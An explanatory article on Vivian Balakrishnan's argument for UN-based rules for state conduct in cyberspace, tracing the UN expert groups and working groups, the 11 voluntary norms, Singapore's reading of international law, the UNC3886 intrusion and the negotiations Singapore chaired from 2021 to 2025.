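# Vivian Balakrishnan on Rules for Cyberspace and International Law in the Digital Domain

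## Balakrishnan, Singapore and the UN's existing rules for cyberspace

Vivian Balakrishnan, a former ophthalmologist, has been Singapore's foreign minister since October 2015. From 2014 to 2021 he was also the minister in charge of Smart Nation, the government's programme for spreading digital technology through public services, business and daily life. His argument about cyberspace draws on both roles. He argues that states need shared rules for what they do to each other through computer networks, based on international law and negotiated at the United Nations. In September 2026 he extended the argument to artificial intelligence and called on states to explore a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements.

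About ten weeks before Balakrishnan took office, the UN published a list of 11 standards for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs). UN documents call this subject "ICT security", which is roughly what others call cybersecurity between states.

### From one resolution to two consensus reports

The subject reached the UN in 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament and security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. The resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 1999), did little more than invite member states to send in their views, including on whether to develop "international principles" for the security of information systems. A month earlier, a UN press summary (United Nations, 1998) had referred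 instead to "international legal regimes". The text may have been redrafted, or the summary may just have been loose. Governments still disagree about whether they want guiding principles or new binding law.

The Assembly passed the problem to Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), made up of officials from a limited number of states. Six groups worked on ICT security before mid-2021. They operated by consensus, so a single member could block a report, and twice the members failed to agree. The Cyber Policy Portal's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, a UN fact sheet from January 2019, gives the sizes and results of the first five groups.

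| Years | Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First GGE | 15 states | No agreement |
| 2009–2010 | Second GGE | 15 states | Call for talks on norms |
| 2012–2013 | Third GGE | 15 states | International law applies |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE | 20 states | The 11 norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE | 25 states | No agreement |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth GGE | 25 states, Singapore among them | Guidance on each norm |
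| 2019–2021 | First Open-Ended Working Group | All UN members | Consensus report |

The first group could not even take its subject for granted: its members discussed whether they should be looking at the content of information or only at the infrastructure that carries it. The second group got further. Its experts wrote, in a passage that UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019) reprints, that existing agreements already included relevant norms and that states could develop more over time. (UNIDIR is the UN's own institute for disarmament research.)

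The legal turning point was the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), in which officials from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that "international law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" to the ICT environment. They also agreed that sovereignty governs what states do with ICTs and gives each state jurisdiction over the infrastructure on its territory. After that, it became hard for any of them to treat cyberspace as lawless, but the experts left the question of how the law applies for further study.

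Two years later, the fourth group produced the 11 norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Only 20 states had negotiated them, but the General Assembly then called by consensus on all members to be guided by the report, which made it closer to a common UN text.

The fifth group broke down in 2017 over international law. According to the United Nations note on its work, the experts were still considering a draft on the last day. Eugene Tan described the stated objections that October in a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The American expert, Michele Markoff, would not accept a draft that in her view failed to explore how international law applied, and she complained that some states were trying to "walk back progress". Cuba, by contrast, objected to treating malicious use of ICTs as a possible armed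 attack. The victim would then gain a right to self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which Cuba argued would not help small states because they lack the means to strike back. Cuba also feared that applying the laws of war to ICTs would make such warfare look legitimate. Some observers blamed Russia and China, but Tan thought this possibly unfair, since both had sat on all the earlier groups, including those that reached agreement. The chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, denied that the group had failed and pointed to broad agreement on practical measures.

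In December 2018 the Assembly set up two bodies: a sixth GGE and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), in which every member state could take part. The OEWG, under the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, finished first, on 12 March 2021. *Six years in the making* (2021), published in The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence think tank, welcomed the first global consensus since 2015. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) was less enthusiastic, noting that Lauber reached consensus by moving the points without universal support into a separate, non-binding chair's summary. The sixth GGE agreed its own report on 28 May. That report is more detailed, but Gronke and Steinbrecher's *International law* (2026) points out that the OEWG's text carries particular weight because all UN members agreed to it.

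### The four parts of the framework

These reports make up what diplomats call the framework for responsible state behaviour, or the UN cyber framework for short. It has four parts.

International law is the first of the four parts and the only binding one. The 2015 experts considered these principles central: the sovereign equality of states, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. The second part is the 11 voluntary norms. The third is confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The standard example is a directory of named contacts, which tells officials whom to call if a power grid fails and they suspect a neighbouring state. The fourth is capacity-building, which means training, funding and technical help for states that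 cannot yet protect themselves or follow the negotiations.

The parts depend on each other. A promise to help a state under attack is worth little if nobody responds to its request, or if those who respond lack the skills to help. The 2015 experts acknowledged that developing countries might be unable to carry out the norms until they acquired adequate capacity.

### The 11 norms

Three of the norms are about restraint. States should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, or harm another state's computer emergency response teams. Three concern cooperation: working together on stability, exchanging information to prosecute criminals and terrorists, and responding when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help. Three more are about domestic security. States should protect their own critical infrastructure,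 safeguard the integrity of the ICT supply chain, and encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly. Under the remaining two, states should consider the evidence carefully before blaming another state for an incident, and should respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.

Under the best-known norm, which concerns critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT operations that are "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that deliberately damage critical infrastructure or keep it from serving the public. Read literally, the first condition limits the norm to acts that are already unlawful, and the norm leaves open which acts those are. The summary at the front of the 2015 report omits this condition, which makes the commitment look broader than it is. The norm also does not clearly cover a state that plants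 malware in a foreign power grid and leaves it dormant, since nothing has yet been damaged or impaired.

Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), the sixth group gave health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples. It added that leaving a sector off the list did not excuse attacks on it. The norm therefore fairly clearly covers services such as hospitals and electricity, but each government decides how far beyond them it extends.

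Under the norm on territory, if a state knows, or hears in good faith from another state, that someone is using networks on its soil for an internationally wrongful act, it should take reasonable steps within its capacity to stop the act. The sixth group added that a government is not expected to monitor all traffic inside its borders, and that one without the means to respond may ask other states or companies for help. Acknowledging a complaint does not mean agreeing with it. An attack from a country's servers does not by itself make that country responsible, which is an important protection for states whose networks carry a lot of other people's traffic.

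Under the norm on emergency response teams, the specialists who contain and repair the damage after an incident, other states should not interfere with the teams, and their own government should not use them for attacks. Medics in war are protected on a similar condition, since they lose their protection if they fight.

### A binding rule and a voluntary norm

Suppose an intelligence service discovers a flaw in software that hospitals around the world depend on. Under the norm on vulnerabilities, its government should encourage responsible reporting so that the maker can fix the flaw. If the service keeps the flaw secret, other governments may criticise it for ignoring the norm, but they have no legal claim under it. If the service uses the flaw to shut down another country's hospitals until that country's government changes a policy, it is coercing another state in its internal affairs,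 which international law forbids. The victim can then hold the attacking state legally responsible and demand that it stop and repair the damage, provided the victim can show who did it.

The 2015 text uses different verbs for norms and law. States "should" follow the norms, but they "must" observe sovereignty and non-intervention and "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts. Even in the section on law, however, the experts wrote "should" about non-state actors who operate from a state's territory. In the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), all UN members confirmed that norms do not replace or alter binding obligations and do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

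The norms therefore only set out expectations that governments can use to judge one another's conduct. The question of whether this is enough goes back to 1998. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe two camps. One considers existing law sufficient and wants to work out how it applies. The other, which includes Russia, China, Cuba and Iran, wants new binding rules to fill the gaps. Some states see no contradiction between the two approaches, because discussing existing law could lead to new rules later.

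### Singapore before it took the chair

Such rules appeal to a small trading state partly for commercial reasons. In 2017 remarks that OpenGov Asia quoted the following year, Balakrishnan urged Southeast Asian countries to cooperate more closely, saying "you can't have seamless digital transactions if you don't have cybersecurity". Small states also mostly lack a large power's ability to deter attackers by threatening to hit back, so they have more to gain from standards that apply to everyone. Cuba argued from the same weakness in 2017 when it resisted language on self-defence.

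Tan argued in his 2017 commentary that norms matter especially to states like Singapore because they set out a small state's rights. He listed protection from attacks on critical infrastructure, political interference and economic espionage, though the 11 norms don't cover economic espionage. He was more guarded in RSIS's *The UN Framework of Responsible State Behaviour for a Secure Cyber Environment* (2024), where he wrote that each breach makes the next more likely and that nobody has settled what counts as an "appropriate" request for help. The norms therefore give a small state some protection, but only to the extent that larger states comply with them.

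Singapore had no seat on the groups that wrote the 2013 and 2015 reports, so it worked through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members. In September 2017, soon after the fifth GGE failed, ASEAN ministers and officials met in Singapore and agreed on the need for basic voluntary norms, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Affirm Importance of Closer Coordination of Cybersecurity Efforts* (2017). Tan suggested that Singapore promote the UN's list of norms as ASEAN chair in 2018. He also warned that China's position on the norms was ambiguous and that pushing hard for them might antagonise neighbours close to Beijing.

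On 19 September 2018 the ministers met again in Singapore, this time under S. Iswaran, the country's minister for communications and information. They agreed "to subscribe in-principle" to all 11 norms and to concentrate on helping members carry them out, according to the chairman's statement from ASEAN (2018). The commitment was soft, since the ministers agreed only in principle to norms that were already voluntary, and the statement set no deadlines. Still, they chose the UN's norms when they could have written a regional list. They also called a rules-based cyberspace an "enabler of economic progress", which is close to Balakrishnan's argument of the year before. Singapore agreed to propose a permanent body to coordinate the region's work, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Agree to Strengthen Cyber Coordination and Capacity-Building Efforts* (2018).

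David Koh, head of the same agency, was the first Singaporean to take a leading role in the UN's talks on cyberspace. In December 2019, at Lauber's request, he chaired a three-day meeting between the OEWG and companies, academics and civil society groups. The sixth GGE opened the following week. Singapore was a member for the first time, and Koh served as its expert.

In *Remarks by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore*, given when that group adopted its report, Koh (2021) praised the guidance on the norms and the material on capacity-building, which he thought especially important for developing countries and for ASEAN. He called the explicit mention of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, "a remarkable achievement". The achievement was narrow, because the experts noted that this law applies only in armed conflict and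 left how and when its principles apply to ICTs for further study. Koh would also have liked to keep passages on attribution and supply chain security that the others had negotiated away, but he said he could live with the compromise. That year Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, became chair of the second OEWG.

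## His case for rules and the law beneath it

Balakrishnan set out his argument on 23 October 2025 at Singapore International Cyber Week, the Cyber Security Agency's annual conference. In *Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025), he began with the Formula One race held on the city's streets two weeks earlier. He said that driving fast takes good brakes, a driver with quick reflexes and a highway code, as well as a powerful engine. In his analogy, cybersecurity is the brakes, and the highway code comes from the talks in which states work out norms.

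He draws two points from the comparison. A driver who trusts the brakes can go faster, and security likewise helps the digital economy, which is close to the commercial argument he made in 2017. The highway code illustrates the need for shared rules, because a country can secure its own systems but cannot write the rules for every other country. The comparison leaves out the police and the courts, which are part of the reason drivers obey a highway code and have no real equivalent in cyberspace.

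The argument has three steps. Balakrishnan first called cybersecurity a domain of the global commons, by which he meant areas beyond borders and problems that no single actor or state can control. His other examples were pandemics, climate change and the responses to industrial revolutions, such as the welfare state. Pandemics and climate change fit this definition well, since one country's failure harms others, but the welfare state is a poor example because countries mostly built their own within their borders.

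He concluded that states need a multilateral approach, with the UN at its centre because no other organisation includes every state. He gave too little support for this step, since an alliance or a regional body might be able to handle a problem too big for one state. Two days earlier at the same conference, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, called basic cooperation the key to a secure cyberspace, "at least between broadly like-minded countries" (*Singapore International Cyber Week*, 2025).

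Balakrishnan's third step partly fills the gap. He argued that agreement at the UN is not sufficient, because the states most at risk are those least equipped to deal with an emergency, and cybersecurity is only as strong as its weakest link. If that is right, well-defended countries cannot make themselves safe by leaving the others out. The weakest-link comparison exaggerates, since a break-in in one country does not open every network elsewhere. But attackers do work through poorly protected machines abroad, and rich countries have many of them. In a July speech, *CSA's 10th Anniversary Dinner* (2025), Shanmugam said that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore the year before, including baby monitors and routers, as part of a global network of hijacked machines.

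On the panel after his address, Balakrishnan said he expected it to be difficult to impose rules on everyone, according to Lee (2025), in *Singapore pushes for dialogue among nations to avoid costly misunderstandings in cyberspace*. He suggested transparency instead, so that voters would understand what their leaders had decided in cyberspace and could press them to do the right thing. That can only work where voters can punish a government and find out what its hackers have done.

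### Government policy and the minister's own framing

Most of this was government policy long before the address. On 29 June 2021, when the Security Council formally took up cybersecurity for the first time, Gafoor (2021) described cyberspace as "fundamentally an issue of managing the global commons" in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative*. He called the UN the only universal forum for developing rules and asked for a strong focus on helping small and developing states. The 2025 argument follows the same three steps in the same order. Gafoor was more specific about the rules. He wanted further work on the 11 norms, accepted that gaps might require new ones, and singled out infrastructure that crosses borders, such as cloud and banking systems, where one attack can disrupt services in several countries.

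The phrase "global commons" is less firmly established than the policy. In *Statement by Mr Mark Seah, Deputy Permanent Representative*, delivered in June 2024, Seah (2024) made the same case to the Council for the UN, international law and capacity-building, but he spoke of a "transboundary" threat and never mentioned a commons. The phrase is also missing from *Cybersecurity*, the standing page on the subject from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The car, the welfare state and the loose definition seem to be Balakrishnan's own. Gafoor used the word "commons" first, but he works for Balakrishnan's ministry, so the idea could have come from either of them.

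Other ministers put the policy more harshly. Shanmugam told the 2025 conference that a cyber arms race had already begun and that everyone would lose under the "law of the jungle". He described Singapore as a staunch advocate of a rules-based order in cyberspace "to the extent that that is possible".

### Singapore's reading of the law

Balakrishnan wanted cooperation "grounded in international law" but did not go into what that law requires. Singapore had set out its view of those requirements in 2021, when members of the sixth GGE submitted national statements on the subject. Its statement takes up about three pages of the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), compared with about twenty for Switzerland's. The statement is Singapore's formal position and is more cautious than a speech.

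The responses open to a victim depend on how serious the act was.

| What the attacking state did | What the victim may do |
|---|---|
| A hostile act that breaks no rule | Retorsion: an unfriendly but lawful step, such as expelling diplomats |
| An internationally wrongful act: one that breaches the state's obligations and is legally attributable to it | Countermeasures: steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state stop or repair the harm |
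| An armed attack | Self-defence, including by force |

Suppose a foreign military's hackers shut down the systems that run Singapore's port for an hour. Nothing is broken and nobody is hurt.

Singapore holds that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory and its independence from other states, "in certain circumstances", but has not specified which. Switzerland, in the same compendium, suggested asking whether the operation violates territorial integrity and whether it interferes with an inherently governmental function. Singapore gave interference with a state's "proper governing functions" as an example of a wrongful act. An operation that prevented customs officers from clearing cargo for an hour might therefore violate sovereignty, while one that only idled commercial cranes for that long might not.

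In June 2021, Britain said that it accepts sovereignty as a general principle but does not think it creates any specific ban on cyber operations beyond the rule against intervention. The statement appears in *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*, part of a collection kept by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Under Britain's approach, an hour-long outage without coercion would probably be lawful, and the victim could respond only with retorsion. Thailand took the opposite view in July 2025, declaring that sovereignty applies in full and that an operation that falls short of force is still a wrongful act, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Singapore is closer to Thailand, though its wording lets it decide case by case. Britain's approach would leave a small state with fewer legal complaints against a stronger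 one.

The attackers' purpose could change the answer. Prohibited intervention means coercing a state in a matter it is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. If the hackers wanted Singapore to turn away another country's warships, an hour could be enough, because Singapore's definition covers attempts to coerce and sets no minimum duration. If they wanted nothing from Singapore, the case is weaker. Under Australia's wider definition of coercion, which includes depriving a state of control over inherently sovereign matters, the attackers would not need to make a demand.

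Singapore would judge whether a cyber operation breaks the UN Charter's ban on force by looking at factors such as the circumstances and the operation's origin, effects, depth of intrusion and target. An operation that lasted an hour and did no harm would be unlikely to qualify. The list sets no threshold, and states could not agree on one at the UN. Gronke and Steinbrecher record that Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland asked for specific language on the point, and that Israel and Russia resisted it.

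### When the port stays shut for months

Now suppose the systems stay down for months, still without physical damage. The International Court of Justice treats an armed attack as the gravest form of force. Singapore, Britain, Australia and Switzerland all accept that a cyber operation qualifies if it causes death, injury or destruction comparable to a conventional attack. Singapore goes further and considers that, in "certain limited circumstances", an operation may be an armed attack even if it causes none of these. Its example is a targeted operation that causes a sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure, which closely resembles the port case.

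Singapore wants the right of self-defence defined broadly, unlike Cuba, which had resisted the whole subject in 2017. Switzerland tied the right to death, serious injury or extensive material damage. Britain listed physical destruction, injury and death as factors without ruling out others, so it might agree with Singapore, but did not commit itself.

In practice, it is hard to tell when this right begins, because on the third day of an outage nobody knows whether it will last a week or four months. Singapore also claims a right to act against an imminent armed attack, which might cover the early weeks if the government had good evidence that the attackers meant to continue. It would count a series of attacks together if one actor, or several acting in concert, launched them, so shutting the port for an hour every night could in principle add up to an armed attack.

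Singapore could take countermeasures against a wrongful act below that threshold, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting the servers behind the operation. In its statement, Singapore adds only that countermeasures must be consistent with international law. Australia and Britain say explicitly that they must be proportionate and cannot involve force. Britain does not think the victim must always give notice first, since a warning could expose secret capabilities.

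The hackers might also route the operation through a third country that had no part in it. A binding version of the norm on territory is called due diligence. Australia thinks that a state which knows of such an operation and can end it should do so. Britain thinks there is not yet enough state practice for a binding rule. Singapore asked for more clarity on the duty's "practical applications, if any", including how much a state must know and what it must do. Singapore did not explain its caution, but as a data hub that carries a lot of foreign traffic, it would have more to police than most states. It does act against hackers operating from its territory. Shanmugam told the 2025 conference that the authorities had identified six foreigners suspected of hacking overseas websites from Singapore, and that the six had also targeted foreign governments.

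If the two countries were already at war, international humanitarian law would apply as well. Singapore accepts that the parties must then distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and may target only the former. A terminal that loads warships could be a lawful target, while one that only brings in food should not be. Even against a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Singapore counts death, injury and damage to civilian objects as harm, but does not mention loss of service. It has therefore left open how to weigh, in wartime, an outage that it might treat as an armed attack in peacetime.

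### A global commons on national territory

Singapore's legal complaint about the port is that other states must not interfere with it because it is on Singapore's territory. In law, a global commons is nearly the opposite. The law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy explains in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025) that lawyers use the term *res communis* for places that no state can bring under its sovereignty, usually citing the high seas and outer space. In the 1990s a surprising number of scholars thought cyberspace was such a place. Governments disagreed, because nearly all the cables, servers and users are in one country or another, and for about 25 years the consensus has been that territorial sovereignty applies online. If Singapore meant "commons" in the legal sense, it would be giving up the basis of its own 2021 position.

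Balakrishnan's definition mostly avoids this, because he was talking about problems more than places. A state can be fully sovereign over its hospitals and still be unable to stop a pandemic alone. Similarly, Singapore can have sovereignty over its port and still need other countries' help to protect it. He made the point less clear by also describing the commons as areas beyond borders, since pandemics and social security are not areas.

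The looser meaning removes the legal contradiction, but a political one remains, because sovereignty entitles a government to control the networks on its territory and managing a shared problem means accepting limits on that control. Krishnamurthy argues that current law has no safeguards against states splitting the internet into national networks. He would borrow from the law of the sea, where a coastal state's rights weaken with distance from the shore and other states keep the right to certain peaceful uses of the water. He proposes this for future law and accepts that the prevailing view of current law is territorial.

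Singapore's 2021 statement contains no such limits, and the government uses its territorial powers. In October 2024 it blocked ten websites that, in its assessment, foreign actors had set up to pose as Singaporean ones. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber diplomacy, sat on the same panel as Balakrishnan. Lee reported her saying that UN agreements had left frictions largely unresolved, including the balance between sovereignty and a global internet. A global commons in Balakrishnan's sense gives states a good reason to negotiate, but they would still have to work out which powers to limit.

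### Attribution and the UNC3886 case

Rules are also of little use unless the victim knows who broke them, because retorsion, countermeasures and self-defence are all aimed at a particular state. Australia distinguishes between the factual question of who carried out an operation, the legal question of whether it breached international law, and the political decision whether to tell anyone. Britain holds, in the statement that CCDCOE reproduces, that no general rule obliges a state to publish its evidence.

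Singapore had to make that political decision in July 2025. On 18 July, at the Cyber Security Agency's anniversary dinner, Shanmugam disclosed that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure "right now". UNC stands for "uncategorised" or "unclassified", because industry analysts have not formally classified the group. He said such sophisticated groups "typically act on State objectives", but he did not name a state. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, had already linked UNC3886 to China.

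Reporters asked him about this the next day. In *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident* (2025), he gave two reasons for naming the group: the government was confident about who the attacker was, and Singaporeans ought to know where the attack was coming from. He gave no reason for not naming a country as well. When a reporter asked whether Singapore was afraid of retaliation, he called this "speculative" and said he did not want to discuss whom the group was linked to. According to The Week's *Singapore asks operators to immediately report suspected cyberattacks* (2025), he again declined to name a country at a cybersecurity exercise soon afterwards. China's embassy rejected any link to the group.

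Analysts have suggested reasons why Shanmugam did not name a country. Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman argued in RSIS's *As Cyber Threats Grow, Singapore Walks a Careful Line* (2025) that doing so could fuel xenophobia, make Singapore appear to side with the United States, and let one issue define its relations with China. He also thought silence might embolden attackers and make it harder to explain the danger to the public. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*, called the approach "naming without (fully) naming" and saw it as a deliberate way for a small state to manage risk. Both accounts are plausible, but they are inferences from what Shanmugam left out.

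On 9 February 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released more detail in *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), but still did not name a state as responsible. UNC3886 had targeted all four major telecommunications operators. In one case it used a previously unknown software flaw to get past a firewall and took a small amount of technical data. Investigators found no evidence that it had disrupted services or obtained customer records. More than 100 defenders worked on the response, which lasted over eleven months.

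The case is hard to classify under Singapore's own legal position. No service failed, nobody was hurt and the government reported no demand, so on the published facts it was not an armed attack and probably not a use of force or a prohibited intervention. The remaining possibility is a violation of sovereignty, but Singapore has not specified which intrusions count as one. Even if the government had been willing to name a state, it might not have had a clear legal claim against it.

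Singapore's public silence weakens the remedy Balakrishnan proposed, because voters cannot press their leaders over an operation that nobody has attributed to their government. The silence does not break any rule, and Singapore may have complained in private. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told reporters at Cyber Week that governments raise their most serious concerns in closed meetings there. Popp, whose country suffered 22 days of coordinated attacks in 2007, wanted attackers to face consequences and wanted the freedom to talk openly about what attackers do.

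A state that acts in self-defence must report it to the Security Council. If the port stayed shut for months and Singapore used force under the right it claimed in 2021, it would have to tell the Council which state it was fighting.

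## The UN working group Singapore chaired, 2021 to 2025

Gafoor became chair of the second OEWG in 2021, the same year Singapore set out its reading of the law, and every member state could dispute such readings in the group. The General Assembly had created it in December 2020, on Russia's initiative. Its mandate, repeated in the group's final report (UN OEWG, 2025), put the further development of norms first and let the group change or add to them "if necessary". The group also had to study threats, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building, and establish a regular dialogue under the UN. Russia later cited this mandate when it complained that the report favoured carrying out existing norms over writing new ones.

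Delegates held 11 substantive sessions between December 2021 and July 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a 2026 UNIDIR volume edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, counts 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers. The sessions produced three annual progress reports and a final report. The unusually long mandate let states develop proposals in stages. In 2022 they agreed in principle to create a directory of contacts, in 2023 they settled its design, and in 2024 the UN launched it. They prepared a permanent forum in the same way, agreeing on guiding principles in 2023, the main rules in 2024 and the remaining details in 2025.

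### The consensus rule and the chair

The group adopted a text if no delegation objected when the chair presented it for adoption. A state could record its disagreement without blocking the text. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from paragraphs that mentioned gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, but the report still counted as a consensus text.

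A chair cannot overrule delegations, and when Gafoor opened the last session on 7 July 2025, he told them "I cannot produce miracles". The transcript is in *Opening of the session* (2025) from Digital Watch, an online observatory that follows international talks on technology. But Gafoor wrote the drafts, chose the order of discussion and decided which amendments went into the next version. By the end of a session, delegations are choosing between the chair's text and no text, so the chair has more influence than the formal rules suggest.

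A separate delegation, rather than Gafoor as chair, spoke for Singapore. It took a middle position on norms, arguing that states should carry out the existing ones, partly to find out which new ones they need.

### The directory and other practical results

The directory of contact points is the group's most concrete result. Each participating government nominates diplomatic and technical contacts. The directory opened on 9 May 2024, and by July 2025 more than 115 states had joined, according to Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs. That is about 60 per cent of the UN's members, so a government dealing with a cyber incident may find that the country it needs to reach is not listed.

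Suppose Singapore traced the attack on its port to servers in another participating country. Its technical contact could look up the counterpart there, describe the traffic and ask for help in stopping it. States agreed that technical requests should be factual and objective. The UN Secretariat has drafted a template for such messages, but states want its use to stay voluntary so that it does not slow urgent contacts. The directory does not oblige the other country to investigate, but under the voluntary norms, it is expected to help.

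To check that the contacts work, the Secretariat runs a "ping" test every six months, and in March 2025 Gafoor organised a four-day simulation exercise. States on both sides of the usual divisions support the directory. In July 2026 Zimbabwe called it one of the group's most practical achievements, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for improvements to the directory at the same meeting.

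States also adopted eight voluntary confidence-building measures, the first such list at the UN. They work mainly through dialogue and sharing information. A government might explain what it means by a technical term or share what it learned from an incident. Iran wanted a further measure to guarantee all states access to the market for ICT security products. The United States, the Netherlands and others refused, and the final report only notes the proposal.

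The group's work on capacity-building produced a plan for a UN web portal where states can find training and share information. India called the portal a milestone. In the final report, states also commended the UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship as a way to extend training beyond technicians to policymakers and senior officials. Their praise shows that the programme is popular, but it is little evidence of what its graduates have changed at home.

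States found it harder to agree on funding. The African and Arab Groups wanted a UN fund with predictable resources. The United States opposed any operational role for the UN, citing the organisation's financial crisis. States left the fund for further discussion, so many developing countries had a forum where they could describe their needs but no assured way to pay for them.

### The last round, May to July 2025

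Gafoor circulated the first version of the final report, the "zero draft", on 23 May 2025. He held two online meetings in June and sent out a revision on 25 June. At the opening of the July session he asked delegations not to make general statements or repeat their national positions, but to propose wording that might bring the sides together. He issued a second revision during the week and the final version overnight into Friday, 11 July.

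That morning he called the text "a very finely balanced package", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). He said he had made only a few "surgical" changes because any further amendment would provoke a counter-request and the whole agreement might collapse. He therefore asked every delegation to drop its remaining requests, and warned that they would all be somewhat disappointed.

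Only India, Vanuatu and Tunisia (for the Arab Group) spoke before Gafoor asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Most of the complaints came afterwards, too late to change the text. Gafoor described the applause as "collective relief".

Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts, and these were the main changes needed to get there.

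| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | A cyber operation may qualify if its scale and effects match those of a conventional use of force | Repeats the ban on force without this test |
| International law | A thematic group of its own | One topic within a broad group |
| Peaceful use | "Exclusively peaceful purposes" | "Peaceful purposes", and use consistent with international law |
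| Checklist for carrying out the norms | Adopt it | Keep discussing it |
| Proposals for new norms | Compile and circulate a list | Possible in future, with no such recommendation |

Neither side got everything it wanted. Iran, Cuba and China wanted to keep "exclusively" because they feared that weaker wording would legitimise the use of force in cyberspace. The United States and others replied that armed forces already use ICTs in war, so the report should insist on the laws of war. The United States also raised the planting of malware in critical infrastructure for later use, which the norms do not clearly cover. The report also omitted this point.

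### A new treaty or clearer existing law

The oldest dispute in these talks is whether states need a binding cyber treaty. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria had put forward a concept for a UN convention. At the July session Nicaragua spoke for a group that included Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, and called legally binding agreements the most effective answer to threats. The European Union argued that new obligations should not take priority over commitments states had already made. In the final report, which let both sides keep their positions, states noted that they might draw up binding obligations in future, "if appropriate", and discussed whether existing law has gaps.

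This dispute also helped to defeat the proposed group on international law, though its opponents came from different camps. The United States feared that some states would use the group to work towards a treaty, and Zimbabwe had suggested that it could help to prepare a comprehensive legal instrument. The EU and Australia thought that law belonged in every discussion, while China said that a separate group would upset the balance between law and norms. The African Group, Egypt, Brazil and Russia regretted the proposal's removal. Egypt pointed out that any recommendation from the group would still have needed consensus, which is a good answer to the American worry.

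States also disagreed over how precisely to describe existing law. The EU, Britain, Australia and South Korea supported the test for the use of force in the zero draft, but Gafoor removed it after Russia, Cuba and Iran objected. The test would have given victims an agreed place to start, though it would not have settled every case. A cyberattack that keeps a port shut without physical damage, for example, has no obvious conventional equivalent.

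Many states, including Switzerland, Brazil and the African Group, wanted the report to affirm that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict. Russia, China, Iran and several others said that states had not agreed on this. The final report lists humanitarian law and human rights law among topics for discussion, and quotes the 2021 experts' passage on humanitarian law without adding to it. Digital Watch slightly overstated the omission when it concluded that the two bodies of law had "not found their place in the text".

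The report also kept the statement that conduct short of force may still breach other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. The statement is useful to Singapore and vague enough for states with quite different views of sovereignty to accept.

### The price of agreement

Several governments thought the compromise went too far. Canada "profoundly regretted" that the report failed to capture the agreement on law that had emerged during the talks, and Australia and Ireland made similar complaints. Vanuatu was sorry to lose references to joint papers that small island states had helped write. Digital Watch called the result "watered-down".

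The criticism is fair if the result is compared with the drafts or five years of debate, but weaker if it is compared with earlier agreements, because states reaffirmed the previous consensus reports and so kept what those reports said about the law.

Gafoor defended the package by saying it would move the talks into a single permanent forum. The UN had run two groups side by side from 2019 to 2021, and a failure in July 2025 could have led to rival bodies again, or to a period with none. India accepted the text partly because a permanent forum could later take up whatever the text left out. El Salvador had wanted more progress on putting the framework into practice, but said small states had gained a great deal from being able to put their priorities on the agenda.

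On balance, the trade looks reasonable. Some states were not ready to accept the deleted passages, and holding out for them would probably have produced no report. But the new forum also decides by consensus, so Russia, Cuba or Iran can block the same sentence on the use of force again.

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Global Mechanism's full name is 25 words long because it was a compromise. France wanted the name to mention responsible state behaviour, while Russia and Iran preferred the old group's wording.

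It meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary that takes decisions and one for two informal thematic groups. The groups, one on specific security challenges and the other on capacity-building, hear from experts and can send draft recommendations to the plenary. A review conference every five years can change their number and scope.

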